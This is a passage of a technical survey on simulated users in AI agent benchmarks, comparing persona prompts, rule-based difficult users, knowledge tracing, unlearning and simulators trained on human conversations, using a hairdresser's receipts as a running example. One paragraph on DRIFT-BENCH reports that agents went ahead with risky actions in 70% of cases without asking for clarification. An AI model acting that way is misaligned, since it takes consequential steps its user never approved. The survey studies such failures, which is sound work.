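Finally, a benchmark's scores may change when the evaluator replaces the model that plays the novice, even if the agents stay the same. If that model also runs one of the agents, that agent may have an advantage. For example, when the simulated hairdresser writes "that year", the agent may be more likely than others to guess which year is meant. This is plausible, but it would need a test with several models in each role.

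In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, a conversation with GPT-4.1 playing both the user and the agent cost only about 15 cents.

### A persona for the hairdresser

For the receipts, an evaluator might write this persona:

> You are a self-employed hairdresser. You want a spreadsheet of your business expenses for your tax return. Your receipts are in a folder called "salon", and the ones marked F are family shopping. You have never kept books and don't know any accounting terms. Write short, casual messages and give details only when the agent asks. You are in a hurry. End the conversation when you are happy with the spreadsheet.

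Each instruction controls less than it appears to:

| Instruction | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| "short, casual messages" | Tone and length | Whether the messages contain the facts that matter |
| "don't know any accounting terms" | The ignorance that the user claims | The accounting that the model knows and may use |
| "only when the agent asks" | When the facts come out | Whether the user understands the question |
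| "in a hurry" | Complaints about time | How many failures the user will put up with |
| "happy with the spreadsheet" | That the user passes judgement before stopping | How carefully the user reads the spreadsheet |

Suppose the agent asks whether to use the cash basis, which means recording an expense on the day it is paid. The simulated hairdresser may reply "no idea what that is lol", as the persona requires. But if the agent then explains the choice badly, the model playing the hairdresser can still work out the right answer from its own knowledge, while a real hairdresser would have to guess.

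Patience and attention are also hard to control with instructions. A language model loses nothing by waiting, and it can read all 48 rows of a spreadsheet as easily as the total at the bottom. An evaluator can control patience more directly by having a program end the conversation with a fixed probability after each unsatisfactory reply. At 10% per reply, about 41% of simulated users would have left after five such replies (1 − 0.9⁵). But the 10% is invented, and the studies of real novices don't provide a better figure.

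### Experts and novices as personas

Barres and colleagues tested a novice persona in a telephone-support setting. The agent must help a simulated customer fix a phone's connection, and the customer can operate a mock phone, for instance by switching off aeroplane mode. The researchers wrote an "Easy" persona, a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills, and a "Hard" one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when asked. A third group of tasks had no persona.

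Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, as one would expect, but with no persona they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Barres and colleagues conclude that personas are important in testing. However, they assigned one persona at random to each of the 114 tasks, so each group contained different tasks, about 38 on average, and some of the differences may come from the tasks. They also acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

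Having to work through a user at all lowered success rates more clearly. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher and that of OpenAI's o4-mini was 25 points higher, so an agent that knows the repair may still fail to talk a customer through it.

Chong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both of their personas on every task. They used tasks from τ²-bench and from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as sending messages and setting reminders. A language model judged which of a task's subgoals the agent had achieved. Averaged over the six agents, the share was as follows:

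| Tasks | Expert persona | Non-expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, easy tasks | 81.3% | 70.5% |
| ToolSandbox | 84.8% | 82.3% |

The airline average combines very different results across models. Mistral Nemo fell from 87% to 49%, GPT-5 stayed at 92%, and GPT-4o rose from 79% to 86%. Success rates in this group move in steps of 20 points, which suggests that it contained only five tasks, so each figure is weak evidence on its own.

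The non-expert persona mainly made conversations longer, as the prompts would suggest. GPT-4.1's best progress per turn on the airline tasks fell from 0.80 to 0.50, but its best attempt at each task achieved every subgoal with either persona. The simulated non-expert has the same full summary of the task as the expert and can't leave early, so an agent that keeps asking will usually get every fact. Some of the lost progress may also come from the limit of 15 turns for airline tasks and 8 for ToolSandbox. More turns would not solve the problem of a real novice who doesn't know the answer.

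### Rules that force difficult behaviour

Instead of relying on a persona, an evaluator can have a program decide when the user becomes difficult. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, start with a cooperative simulated user and use further language models to change its goal or its messages. They chose four behaviours from marketing research and records of real conversations, and tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from an older collection, MultiWOZ. With the cooperative user, the agents succeeded 29.7% of the time on τ-bench and 61.0% on MultiWOZ. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points:

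| Behaviour | What triggers it | τ-bench | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for unavailable services | Before the conversation, a model adds three requests to the goal that the agent's tools can't fulfil | −3.0 | −6.9 |
| Going off on tangents | A model adds unrelated remarks to the user's messages, and a complaint if the agent ignores them | −7.0 | −14.4 |
| Impatience | The agent reports a failure, or has every fact but has not finished. Anger becomes more likely each time | −2.9 | −5.9 |
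| Incomplete messages | A model shortens a message to a few words, or the message breaks off at a random point | −1.9 | −11.5 |

The strongest agent, GPT-4.1-mini, never lost more than 6 points to a single behaviour, but combinations were harder for it. When the user both went off topic and sent incomplete messages, its success rate on MultiWOZ fell from 92.7% to 76.1%.

Some of these losses depend on the test as much as on the user. Agents had 30 steps per task, and each reply to small talk or an angry remark used one. Shim and colleagues found that 30 steps were generally enough, but the weakest agent, GPT-4.1-nano, ran out much more often when the user went off on tangents. All five agents apologised far more to impatient users, and these apologies also used up steps. Most of the losses from incomplete messages occurred in MultiWOZ, where agents had to look up how their tools worked and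 often invented settings instead. The τ-bench agents had the full documentation from the start.

Only two of the four behaviours, asking for an unavailable service and sending an incomplete message, closely resemble what novices did in the usability study by Shome and colleagues. The first reflects a wrong belief about the agent, and the second leaves something out. A chatty customer may be an expert, and the impatient user gets angry but doesn't leave, unlike a novice who gives up. A tracker records which facts the user has given, any fact lost in a broken-off message comes up again later, and another model blocks premature endings. If some information still doesn't reach the agent, the researchers rerun the conversation.

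This guarantee lets Shim and colleagues attribute an agent's failure to the way it handled the user rather than to missing facts. But it makes the simulator unsuitable for estimating how often novices succeed, since real novices leave some facts out entirely. The guarantee probably inflates agents' success rates, although the simulator's constant tangents may lower them.

Shim and colleagues also tried simply describing the difficult behaviour in the prompt. With six pairs of behaviours on MultiWOZ, this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success from 93.5% to an average of 88.3%. Their own rule-based simulator lowered it from 92.7% to 80.9%. Nine human judges preferred the rule-based simulator's conversations about 70% of the time, but they did not compare either simulator with recordings of real users.

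### Faults written into the request

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the difficulty into the opening request and let a simulated user help to repair it. Their tasks involve operating systems, databases and online services. They kept a task only if at least two of three models could solve it with complete instructions. A language model then rewrites the instructions to contain one of four faults, which for the receipts might look like this:

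- **Intention:** "My receipts are a mess." (The agent can't tell what the hairdresser wants.)
- **Premise:** "Add these to last year's spreadsheet." (There is no such spreadsheet.)
- **Parameter:** "List the receipts from the tax year." (The year is missing.)
- **Expression:** "Leave out the other ones." (It is unclear which receipts these are.)

The first message already contains the fault, but the persona matters only if the agent asks for clarification. Bao and colleagues took five personas from a psychological classification of how people make decisions: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. None describes a lack of skill, although the dependent user, who often asks what the agent thinks would work best, is fairly close to the hairdresser. With every persona, the simulator receives both the faulty request and the original intention, and guides the agent towards that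 intention.

Performance dropped by about 40% under these faults, and agents went ahead with risky actions in 70% of cases without first asking for clarification. Conversation with the user helped in operating systems and databases, where an agent can inspect the system for itself, but made results worse with online services. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the agent having too much text to keep track of. Evaluators therefore can't assume that adding a simulated user, even one who knows the answers, always improves an agent's results.

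*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with prewritten user messages instead of a live simulator. For its benchmark, RUT-Bench, a language model first writes an ideal user's messages for each task. Controlled rewriting then introduces one of six behaviours: leaving information out, giving too much, making up details, switching goals, setting contradictory conditions, or being impatient and hostile. Because the messages are prewritten, the agent's actions can't trigger or prevent the behaviour. None of the 19 models tested succeeded on more than 40% of the tasks overall, and nearly all did noticeably worse with the more difficult users.

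The fixed messages are easy to reproduce but can't respond to the agent's questions. Yang and colleagues also require that the agent be able to infer every necessary detail from the conversation. A conversation in which a hairdresser never explains what the letter F means would fail this check, even if a real hairdresser would leave that out.

RUT-Bench offers a rough estimate of how common difficult behaviour is, which an evaluator needs to mix easy and difficult users realistically. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. It classed 22.6% as less than ideal, most often because information was missing. The true share may be higher, because a request can look complete to a reader who doesn't know what the person wanted. For example, "List my receipts from the salon folder" seems clear unless the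 reader knows that the folder also holds family shopping receipts, which the hairdresser didn't want listed. The figure also covers chatbot users of every skill level, so it can't be used as the rate for novices.

### Why an assistant model makes a poor novice

There are three likely reasons why these simulated users are easier to work with than a novice, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best documented problem is that the simulator sees the whole goal. Chong and colleagues gave both personas the full task summary, Bao and colleagues supplied the true intention, and Shim and colleagues made sure every fact reached the agent. A simulated user of this kind can withhold a fact but can't be unaware of it. The programming students in StudentEval, by contrast, often failed because they didn't realise that a detail such as rounding mattered, and a follow-up question would have had to draw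 their attention to it.

A second reason is that the model has knowledge the novice lacks, as in the cash-basis example. It is less certain how often this knowledge affects the simulated user's replies, and none of these benchmarks measured it. An evaluator could ask simulated and real hairdressers the same bookkeeping questions and compare their mistakes. If the simulated hairdressers got more answers right, or got different ones wrong, the persona would be controlling only what the simulated hairdressers claim not to know.

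The third explanation is that developers train assistant models to be clear and cooperative, and that this carries over when the model plays a user. In Shim and colleagues' prompt-only simulator, asking a model to be difficult had a fairly small effect, which fits this explanation. But they didn't compare models with different training, and the small effect could have other causes. The prompt also gave the model a goal, which conflicts with being difficult, and a model may follow an instruction about manner less closely as the conversation gets longer.

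The telephone-support results count slightly against this explanation. If assistant training were the main influence, a simulated customer without a persona should have been the easiest to help, but agents did no better with it than with the retired librarian. This evidence is weak because the tasks differed. The effect of assistant training on simulated novices remains a reasonable conjecture until someone tests it directly by giving the same persona to a model before and after its assistant training and comparing the conversations.

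### Checking that a simulator follows its instructions

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that τ-bench gives its simulated customer too much freedom to steer and end the conversation, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent or the simulator caused a failure. Their benchmark has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps for everyday activities such as shopping and music. In each task, the agent has to consult the user because the request is ambiguous, turns out to be impossible or needs approval.

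The model playing the user receives a list of questions and answers containing exactly the information that the agent lacks. When the agent asks something, the simulated user decides whether the question matches one on the list. If it does, the simulated user gives that answer in natural language. Otherwise, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks with this simulated user and 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's information directly. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding out what the user knew.

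Chen and colleagues found that deciding on a match before replying made the simulator more reliable. For τ-bench and τ²-bench, researchers counted the simulated customer's errors, but in different ways:

| Simulator | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Failed conversations in which the user caused the failure | 2–4% |
| τ²-bench, airline | Conversations with any error by the user | 47% |
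| τ²-bench, shop | Conversations with any error by the user | 40% |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | Conversations with any error by the user | 16% |

Barres and colleagues found that the simulated airline customer made the task impossible in 13% of conversations. GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of the airline tasks, so at that rate the simulator would account for roughly 30% of failures, far more than the 2–4% that Yao and colleagues reported for the original benchmark, τ-bench. The τ-bench figure leaves out harmless errors, which explains part of the difference, but the two groups probably also judged errors differently.

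All these checks treat a departure from the instructions as an error. Chen and colleagues designed their simulator to meet this standard by giving the right answer whenever the agent asks the right question. A real hairdresser who misread the question and named the wrong year would fail these checks. A low error rate would therefore be good evidence that the simulated user didn't cause the agent's failures, but not that it makes a novice's mistakes. A simulator could follow its instructions perfectly and still be much better informed, more attentive and more patient than a real hairdresser.

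Some novice-like mistakes occur by accident. In one τ-bench conversation, the simulated customer approved a lamp recommended by the agent without checking whether it had the right features. Yao and colleagues list this among the simulator's limitations, but they also point out that real users vary in skill and knowledge and that agents have to cope with them. Making the simulator check more carefully would have made it more reliable but less like an inattentive customer. To decide whether to keep such a mistake, an evaluator would need to know how often real customers make it.

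## Simulators with restricted knowledge or trained on human data

A persona can include an instruction to act ignorant, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge. Researchers have tried to fix this by restricting what the simulated person can know or see, and by training the simulator on messages written by real people. The work on restricting knowledge comes from education, where researchers want simulated students for testing teaching methods. These students do a task themselves instead of directing an agent, but they have the same fault as the simulated hairdresser, because the model has knowledge that a real student would lack.

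### Tracking what a simulated student knows

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates a beginner who writes Python programs for physics and mathematics problems. It is meant to correct competency bias, the paper's term for the tendency of language models to produce correct solutions even when told to play a struggling student. A plainly prompted model solved a task about a flying particle in all 50 runs, in only about six steps.

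BEAGLE breaks each problem into 11 to 14 skills, such as writing a loop or converting degrees to radians. For each skill it keeps an estimate, P(L), of the probability that the student has mastered it. The method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from tutoring research of the 1990s and needs four numbers:

- **Initial mastery**, 0.10, is the estimate at the start.
- **Slip**, S = 0.05, is the chance that a student who has the skill gets it wrong anyway.
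- **Guess**, G = 0.20, is the chance that a student without the skill gets it right.
- **Learning**, T = 0.25, is the chance that a student without the skill acquires it by practising once.

A program inspects the student's code and decides whether it applies each skill correctly. After a correct use, the estimate becomes

P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

With the starting values, this is (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275, or about 0.35. The student may also have learned something from the attempt, so BEAGLE adds the learning step:

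0.35 + (1 − 0.35) × 0.25 ≈ 0.51

After a mistake, the formula is P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]. The estimate drops below 0.01, and the learning step then raises it to about 0.26. After further mistakes, it never exceeds about 0.27.

BEAGLE converts the skill estimate into an instruction for the model. A skill below 0.3 counts as unknown, one from 0.3 up to 0.7 as partly known, and anything higher as mastered. One success makes an unknown skill partly known, and a second in a row raises the estimate to about 0.87, which counts as mastered. This is generous, because a student who guesses correctly 20% of the time will guess correctly twice in a row 4% of the time.

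Some skills are blocked altogether. The prompt describes the student as never having heard of the concept, and the estimate stays frozen. Only a hint from a simulated tutor can unfreeze it. When the researchers blocked Python's mathematics library, one simulated student made up its own sine function by dividing the angle by 90. In the receipts example, an evaluator could block the concept of the tax year so that the simulated hairdresser would not bring it up until the agent had explained it. The model could still disregard the block, because it is only an instruction.

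### Controlling when the student acts and sees errors

BEAGLE also controls how the student works. A program decides whether the student is planning, acting, monitoring or reflecting, using probabilities estimated from nine recorded student sessions. It draws the length of each phase from a distribution fitted to those sessions, because some weak students move on at once while others stay stuck for a long time. While the student is acting impulsively, BEAGLE hides the text of error messages. It also splits the model's work into two calls, one to write a plan and the other to write code that follows the plan, even if the plan is bad.

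Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. In the table, "distance" measures how differently simulated and real students divided their time between writing, debugging and assessing code (0 means identical). "Recurring errors" is the share of a run's error types that appeared at least twice. A language model rated realism from 1 to 3.

| Version | Average steps | Distance | Recurring errors | Realism |
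|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6 | 3.82 | 7.8% | 1.18 |
| Full BEAGLE | 29 | 0.31 | 86.2% | 2.44 |
| Without knowledge tracing | 29 | 0.26 | 90.2% | 2.33 |
| Without the timed phases | 27 | 6.81 | 83.2% | 2.38 |
| Plan and code in one call | 26 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 1.88 |

Knowledge tracing made little difference. Without the timed phases, the simulated student no longer divided its time as real students do, and with planning and coding in one call, the model again quietly corrected its own mistakes. The novice-like behaviour therefore seems to come mainly from controlling the process. For the blocked concepts, Wang and colleagues give examples but no comparable measurement. They also compare the 86.2% only with results from other simulators, so it is unclear whether real students repeat errors that often.

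The restrictions become less effective as the underlying model improves. With the same controls, the simulated student solved the particle problem in 10% of runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88% on Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading the simulator's model could therefore turn a struggling novice into a fairly good one, even with the same prompts.

A separate setting is meant to produce stronger or weaker students. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger students solved the problem 40 percentage points more often than the weaker ones, but on the other five models the difference was at most 4 points in either direction. Changing how the persona spoke affected how often the student sounded certain but barely changed the success rate (12.7% and 13.6%).

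BEAGLE includes a partial version of giving up. In the recorded sessions, low-scoring students were off topic 9.2% of the time and high-scoring ones 3.7%, so the program occasionally makes the simulated student go off topic for a step before returning to the task. The simulation doesn't include students who quit for good, as the hairdresser might.

### Who judged the students' realism

Wang and colleagues asked 71 people to tell BEAGLE's code sequences from those of real students. About two-thirds were graduate students or undergraduates, and the rest included professional programmers, hobbyists, beginners and a few teachers. Each watched 12 animated sequences, half of them real, and labelled them human or artificial. They were right 52.8% of the time. They recognised 62.2% of the real sequences but 43.4% of the artificial ones, because they tended to label sequences human. Graduate students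 and professionals did no better than beginners.

This is good evidence that BEAGLE's code looks like a student's. If the 852 judgements were independent, the 95% interval for accuracy would be about 49% to 56%, so the raters could spot the simulation only slightly better than chance, if at all. But they saw only code, without the student's remarks or any timing, and a program had first broken BEAGLE's large changes into small typing steps. They also saw no sequences from the plainly prompted model, so we can't tell from this test how much of the resemblance is due to BEAGLE's controls. The remarks matter most for a simulated operator, because an agent reacts to what its operator types.

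The realism scores in the table are weaker evidence. A language model awarded them using a list of signs to look for. It marked a student down for naming an error before running the code, and BEAGLE's prompts forbid this too. A simulator whose instructions resemble the marking scheme will score well whether or not real students behave that way. Two doctoral students rated 30 sequences and mostly agreed with the judging model, but all 30 came from BEAGLE.

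### Removing knowledge from the model itself

A more drastic approach is to remove the knowledge from the model through machine unlearning, which is further training that suppresses chosen material while trying to leave the rest intact. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) did this in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python.

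They selected the 16 most common of the 22 concepts in the collection and set aside half the questions on those concepts for the model to forget. They replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model towards those. They used another tenth of the questions, along with all those on the other six concepts, to preserve the model's remaining knowledge, and kept the last 40% for testing.

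The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions on the chosen concepts, and to below 50% when they used 40% or more. An evaluator could therefore roughly set how ignorant the simulated student is, which a persona prompt does not allow.

Song and colleagues then used two methods to test whether the student could learn again. The first retrained it on the questions it had forgotten, with the correct answers. The second used another language model as a coach. The student answered a question and explained its choice, a judging model assessed both, and the coach explained any mistake. The researchers then trained the student on this explanation and had it retry the question. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, but recovery was less complete after heavier unlearning.

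In one dialogue, the student first claimed that a Python feature for linking two errors was meant to hide one of them from attackers. After coaching, it chose the right answer and explained it correctly. Song and colleagues regard this as real conceptual change, but the student had just been trained on an explanation of the same question, so it may have memorised the answer.

Nobody compared these students with human ones. Language models judged the answers, and the coach's model also polished the student's grammar and tone. According to the abstract, unlearning produces more novice-like responses than prompting alone, but the paper leaves a comparison with prompting to future work. The results do show that the unlearned models get more questions wrong.

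Novices' mistakes also follow a pattern, and these models learned their mistakes from wrong answers that the researchers supplied. If the simulated hairdresser had unlearned bookkeeping this way, it might no longer use hidden knowledge to choose the right accounting basis, but it might also make errors that no hairdresser would make.

### Training a model to write the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act as the user instead of taking knowledge away from an assistant. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned from 343,951 English conversations in the WildChat collection. It learned to write the human's messages rather than the assistant's replies, which are the usual target when training on such data.

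GPT-4o first read each conversation and summarised what the person wanted in general terms, without details. The researchers then cut the conversation into training examples. One with three user messages gives four examples, as in this invented case:

| What the model sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| Goal: organise receipts for a tax return | "can you put my receipts in a spreadsheet" |
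| The goal, the first message and the reply | "not the ones marked F" |
| The goal and the conversation up to the second reply | "whats the last column" |
| The goal and the whole conversation | A marker that ends the conversation |

The summary has to be vague for this to work. An evaluator could not steer the simulated user towards a particular task without giving it a goal, but the model just repeated the goal when it included every detail.

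UserLM-8b predicted people's messages much better than prompted assistants did, including in a collection of conversations it had not trained on. It also did better when trained from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a model already trained as an assistant. Only the starting point differed, so this supports the suspicion that assistant training makes a model worse at playing a user. However, the test measured how well the model fits ordinary users' wording, not whether it makes novices' mistakes.

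### Splitting a goal, keeping to it and stopping

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with GPT-4o prompted to write like a user, for example by spreading details over several messages and making occasional typos.

| Test | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o as user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the stated goal (lower is better) | 2.7% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Kept to the goal when offered something else | 94.7% | 71.0% | Not measured |
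| Did not answer its own question | 94.0% | 38.9% | Not measured |
| Ended the conversation where the person had (F1 score, 0–100) | 63.5 | 1.4 | Not applicable |

The first row measures how many words the messages share with the summary, though it is meant to show whether the user splits a goal across turns. A user who rewords everything in the first message or leaves out half the facts would also get a low figure. A better test would record which message each fact appeared in.

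To test whether the simulated user kept to its goal, the researchers had the assistant say that it did not know the answer and suggest another topic. UserLM-8b insisted on its question 94.7% of the time. That makes the simulator dependable, but a novice who trusts the agent might well go along with the suggestion, and without a comparable figure for people it is hard to say whether this rate is realistic or too high.

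The third test is the most direct evidence that a prompted model uses knowledge its character should lack. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer about 61% of the time. UserLM-8b did so only 6% of the time, even though nobody had removed any knowledge from it. A prompted model playing a hairdresser might likewise explain the cash basis to an agent that seemed confused about it.

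The F1 score in the last row combines the share of the simulator's endings that came at the right point with the share of real endings it caught. Prompted assistants rarely stopped in the right place (the best, GPT-4o-mini, scored 15.3), so a trained user simulator is a large improvement for simulating people who give up. But a log ends the same way whether the person was satisfied, gave up or was interrupted. UserLM-8b therefore learned when people stop but not why, and an evaluator cannot treat how often it ends conversations as a rate of abandonment.

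The choice of simulated user also changed the assistant's scores. In 650 conversations about short mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% with UserLM-8b as the user and 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but no people did these tasks, and UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the necessary information (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o). It often added demands too, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands. An assistant that follows an invented demand could fail a check written for the original task, so flaws in the simulator may explain part of the 17-point drop.

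### Learning people's mistakes in ChatBench

Researchers need people and simulators to attempt the same tasks to test whether a harder simulated user is also more accurate. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had online workers consult a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It paid them $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The public dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations.

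People used the chatbot the way a benchmark does in only 34% of conversations, restating the question almost exactly and submitting the chatbot's answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations where the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. Most of these people had asked something slightly different, often leaving out information that the problem needed. This source of error was much less likely in Zhang's biology study, where participants could paste in an expert's question.

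The researchers then built a simulated user from GPT-4o. It is given the question, writes an opening message, and after each reply either writes another message or chooses an answer. Without further training, it greatly overestimated how well people do with a chatbot, with a simulated success rate of 100% on far too many questions. It also failed to reproduce people's mistakes.

For the remedy, they trained the simulator on people's conversations about 237 of the questions. As with UserLM-8b, each human message became something for the model to reproduce. The last example from every conversation contained the answer that the person had chosen, even if it was wrong, so the simulator learned to make mistakes as well as to phrase messages. The researchers then tested it on questions it had not seen and compared its success rate on each with people's:

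| What estimates people's success | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The correlation measures how well each method predicts which questions people will get right. The average error is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual success rates, so with an error of 0.15, the simulator might predict 75% or 45% where people achieved 60%. Training improved both measures for both chatbots.

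Before training, the simulated user predicted the pattern of people's successes less well than testing the chatbot alone did, so adding a simulated user does not automatically bring a test closer to human results. For Llama, even the trained simulator had only a slightly higher correlation than the chatbot alone (0.65 versus 0.61), although its average error was smaller.

Some of the remaining error is probably noise in the human data. The dataset contains about nine conversations per question and chatbot. If the true success rate is 60%, a rate measured from nine conversations will be off by about 13 points on average through chance alone. The simulator's true error may therefore be smaller than 0.15, but checking this would require more people per question.

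The workers also had a ready-made question with four possible answers, while the hairdresser has to come up with the question and has no options to choose from. A simulator trained on ChatBench learns how people pass on a problem that someone else has stated, which is only part of what a novice does with an agent.

### Building a simulated user from a recorded session

A recording of someone directing an agent contains the missing parts, including the opening request, the corrections and the point where the person stops. But an evaluator can't just send the recorded messages to a new agent. If the hairdresser wrote "you put the dog food in twice" and the new agent didn't make that mistake, the message makes no sense.

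Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, a different team from the one behind RealSWE, offer a way round this for coding agents. Language models read a session and extract what the user wanted, what would count as satisfying each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. For the receipts, one wish might be to remove duplicates, and the condition for mentioning it would be that the hairdresser sees one. The replay then works as follows:

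1. The new agent gets the original files and the user's real opening request.
2. After each of the agent's turns, a language model checks which wishes the agent has met and which conditions have arisen.
3. The simulator updates its list. A wish can be blocked, ready to mention, already mentioned, dropped, or abandoned because the agent has stopped making progress on it.
4. A language model chooses what to mention next and writes the message in the recorded person's style.
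5. The replay ends when every wish is met, dropped or abandoned, or when nothing has changed for several turns.

The score depends on both the result and the effort required from the user. It equals the share of goals met times (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1), where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 90% of the goals but needs eight messages where the real user sent five, its score is 0.9 × 6/9, or 60%.

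### Testing the replay

Kim and colleagues compared this simulator with three others on 89 recorded sessions. The goal-prompted simulator gets the same wishes with no conditions, SWE-Interact plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time, and SWE-Together has a script of the recorded messages with rules for when to send each.

In the similarity test, each simulator wrote the user's next reply, and a language model rated its similarity to the real one from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated this with reworded sessions. In the adaptation test, they replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. A simulated user who shares the real person's objections should give the second agent better scores. The last column shows how often that happened, counting ties as half.

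| Simulator | Similarity, recorded sessions | Similarity, reworded sessions | Better agent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

SWE-WhatIf was the only one of these four for which the better agent won significantly more often than chance. In the adaptation test, the better agent won 52 sessions, lost 23 and tied 14. The test assumes that the real user would have preferred an agent that avoided the objectionable actions, which is reasonable, but nobody checked this with the users. SWE-WhatIf scored only slightly higher on similarity than SWE-Together's script, and its score of 49 out of 100 means its replies still differed considerably from the real ones.

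The researchers also looked for four kinds of error in the simulated messages. This is the share of replays that contained each at least once:

| Simulator | Premature | Extra | Passive | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

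A premature request comes earlier than it did in the recording. If the simulated hairdresser explains the letter F before the agent has opened the folder, the agent gets help that the agent in the recording would not have had yet. An extra request is for work the real person never wanted, such as another round of checks, which may lead the agent to find a mistake that a novice would have missed. Both errors can therefore make an agent look better than it is. In a passive message, the simulator tells the agent to carry on where the real person stepped in. An omitted request leaves out something that still matters. These two errors are more likely to make the agent look worse, because it misses a correction or a fact.

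More than half of SWE-WhatIf's replays contained an extra request, so even the best of these simulators often supervises more than the person did. The figures count replays, not messages, and a language model did the labelling.

Sixteen users of coding agents also judged replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five found the simulated version wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on things they would have let go. Such persistence matters when simulating novices, who may stop much sooner than a program that waits for several turns without progress.

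Which agent did best also depended on how users revealed what they wanted. Over 58 sessions, GPT-6 Sol came first when the opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first when it was brief. These rankings are tentative because each session was replayed only once and each group had only 26 to 32 sessions. They suggest that a simulator built from people who write careful requests could rank the wrong agent first for people who write less carefully.

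### Whose behaviour these simulators copy

None of these simulators learned from novices directing agents. BEAGLE's students write the code themselves, so they see errors that an agent would fix or hide from its operator. WildChat's users have every level of skill, and Naous and colleagues recommend working with real people to understand a specific group. SWE-WhatIf's sessions come from developers who chose to publish their work, many of them early adopters of coding agents.

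The way sessions were selected makes SWE-WhatIf even less representative of novices. The adaptation test needs an action that the user objected to, so Kim and colleagues kept only sessions in which the user pushed back at least once. This excludes anyone who always accepts what the agent produces. Kim and colleagues also assume that a user who said nothing was content. That may well be true of a developer, but the hairdresser may say nothing because they haven't noticed that a receipt appears twice.

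A recording also cannot show how the person would have reacted to a different agent. If the new agent adds a sales tax column that the recorded agent did not, the session doesn't show whether the hairdresser would ask about it, ignore it, or get scared and stop. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user ignores anything the recording has no evidence about, and it never makes a request that the real user did not make. It also reads every action the agent takes, though a real person might only skim them.

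Recording the same novices with two different agents would reduce this uncertainty. An evaluator could build a simulated hairdresser from the session with one agent, then check how well it predicts what the real hairdresser did with the other. Recording twenty hairdressers working on their own receipts, without an interviewer's help, would also provide some of the first direct evidence of when such people give up.

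## Comparing simulated users with people

Until someone makes such recordings, the best evidence on whether simulated users resemble people comes from studies that give both the same tasks and the same AI system. ChatBench did this with multiple-choice questions. Two later studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people, and a third compared real and simulated members of the public seeking medical advice from a chatbot. The system usually succeeded more often when a general-purpose model played the user than when a person did, but the gap ranged from almost nothing to at least 26 percentage points.

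### 451 people in place of a simulated customer

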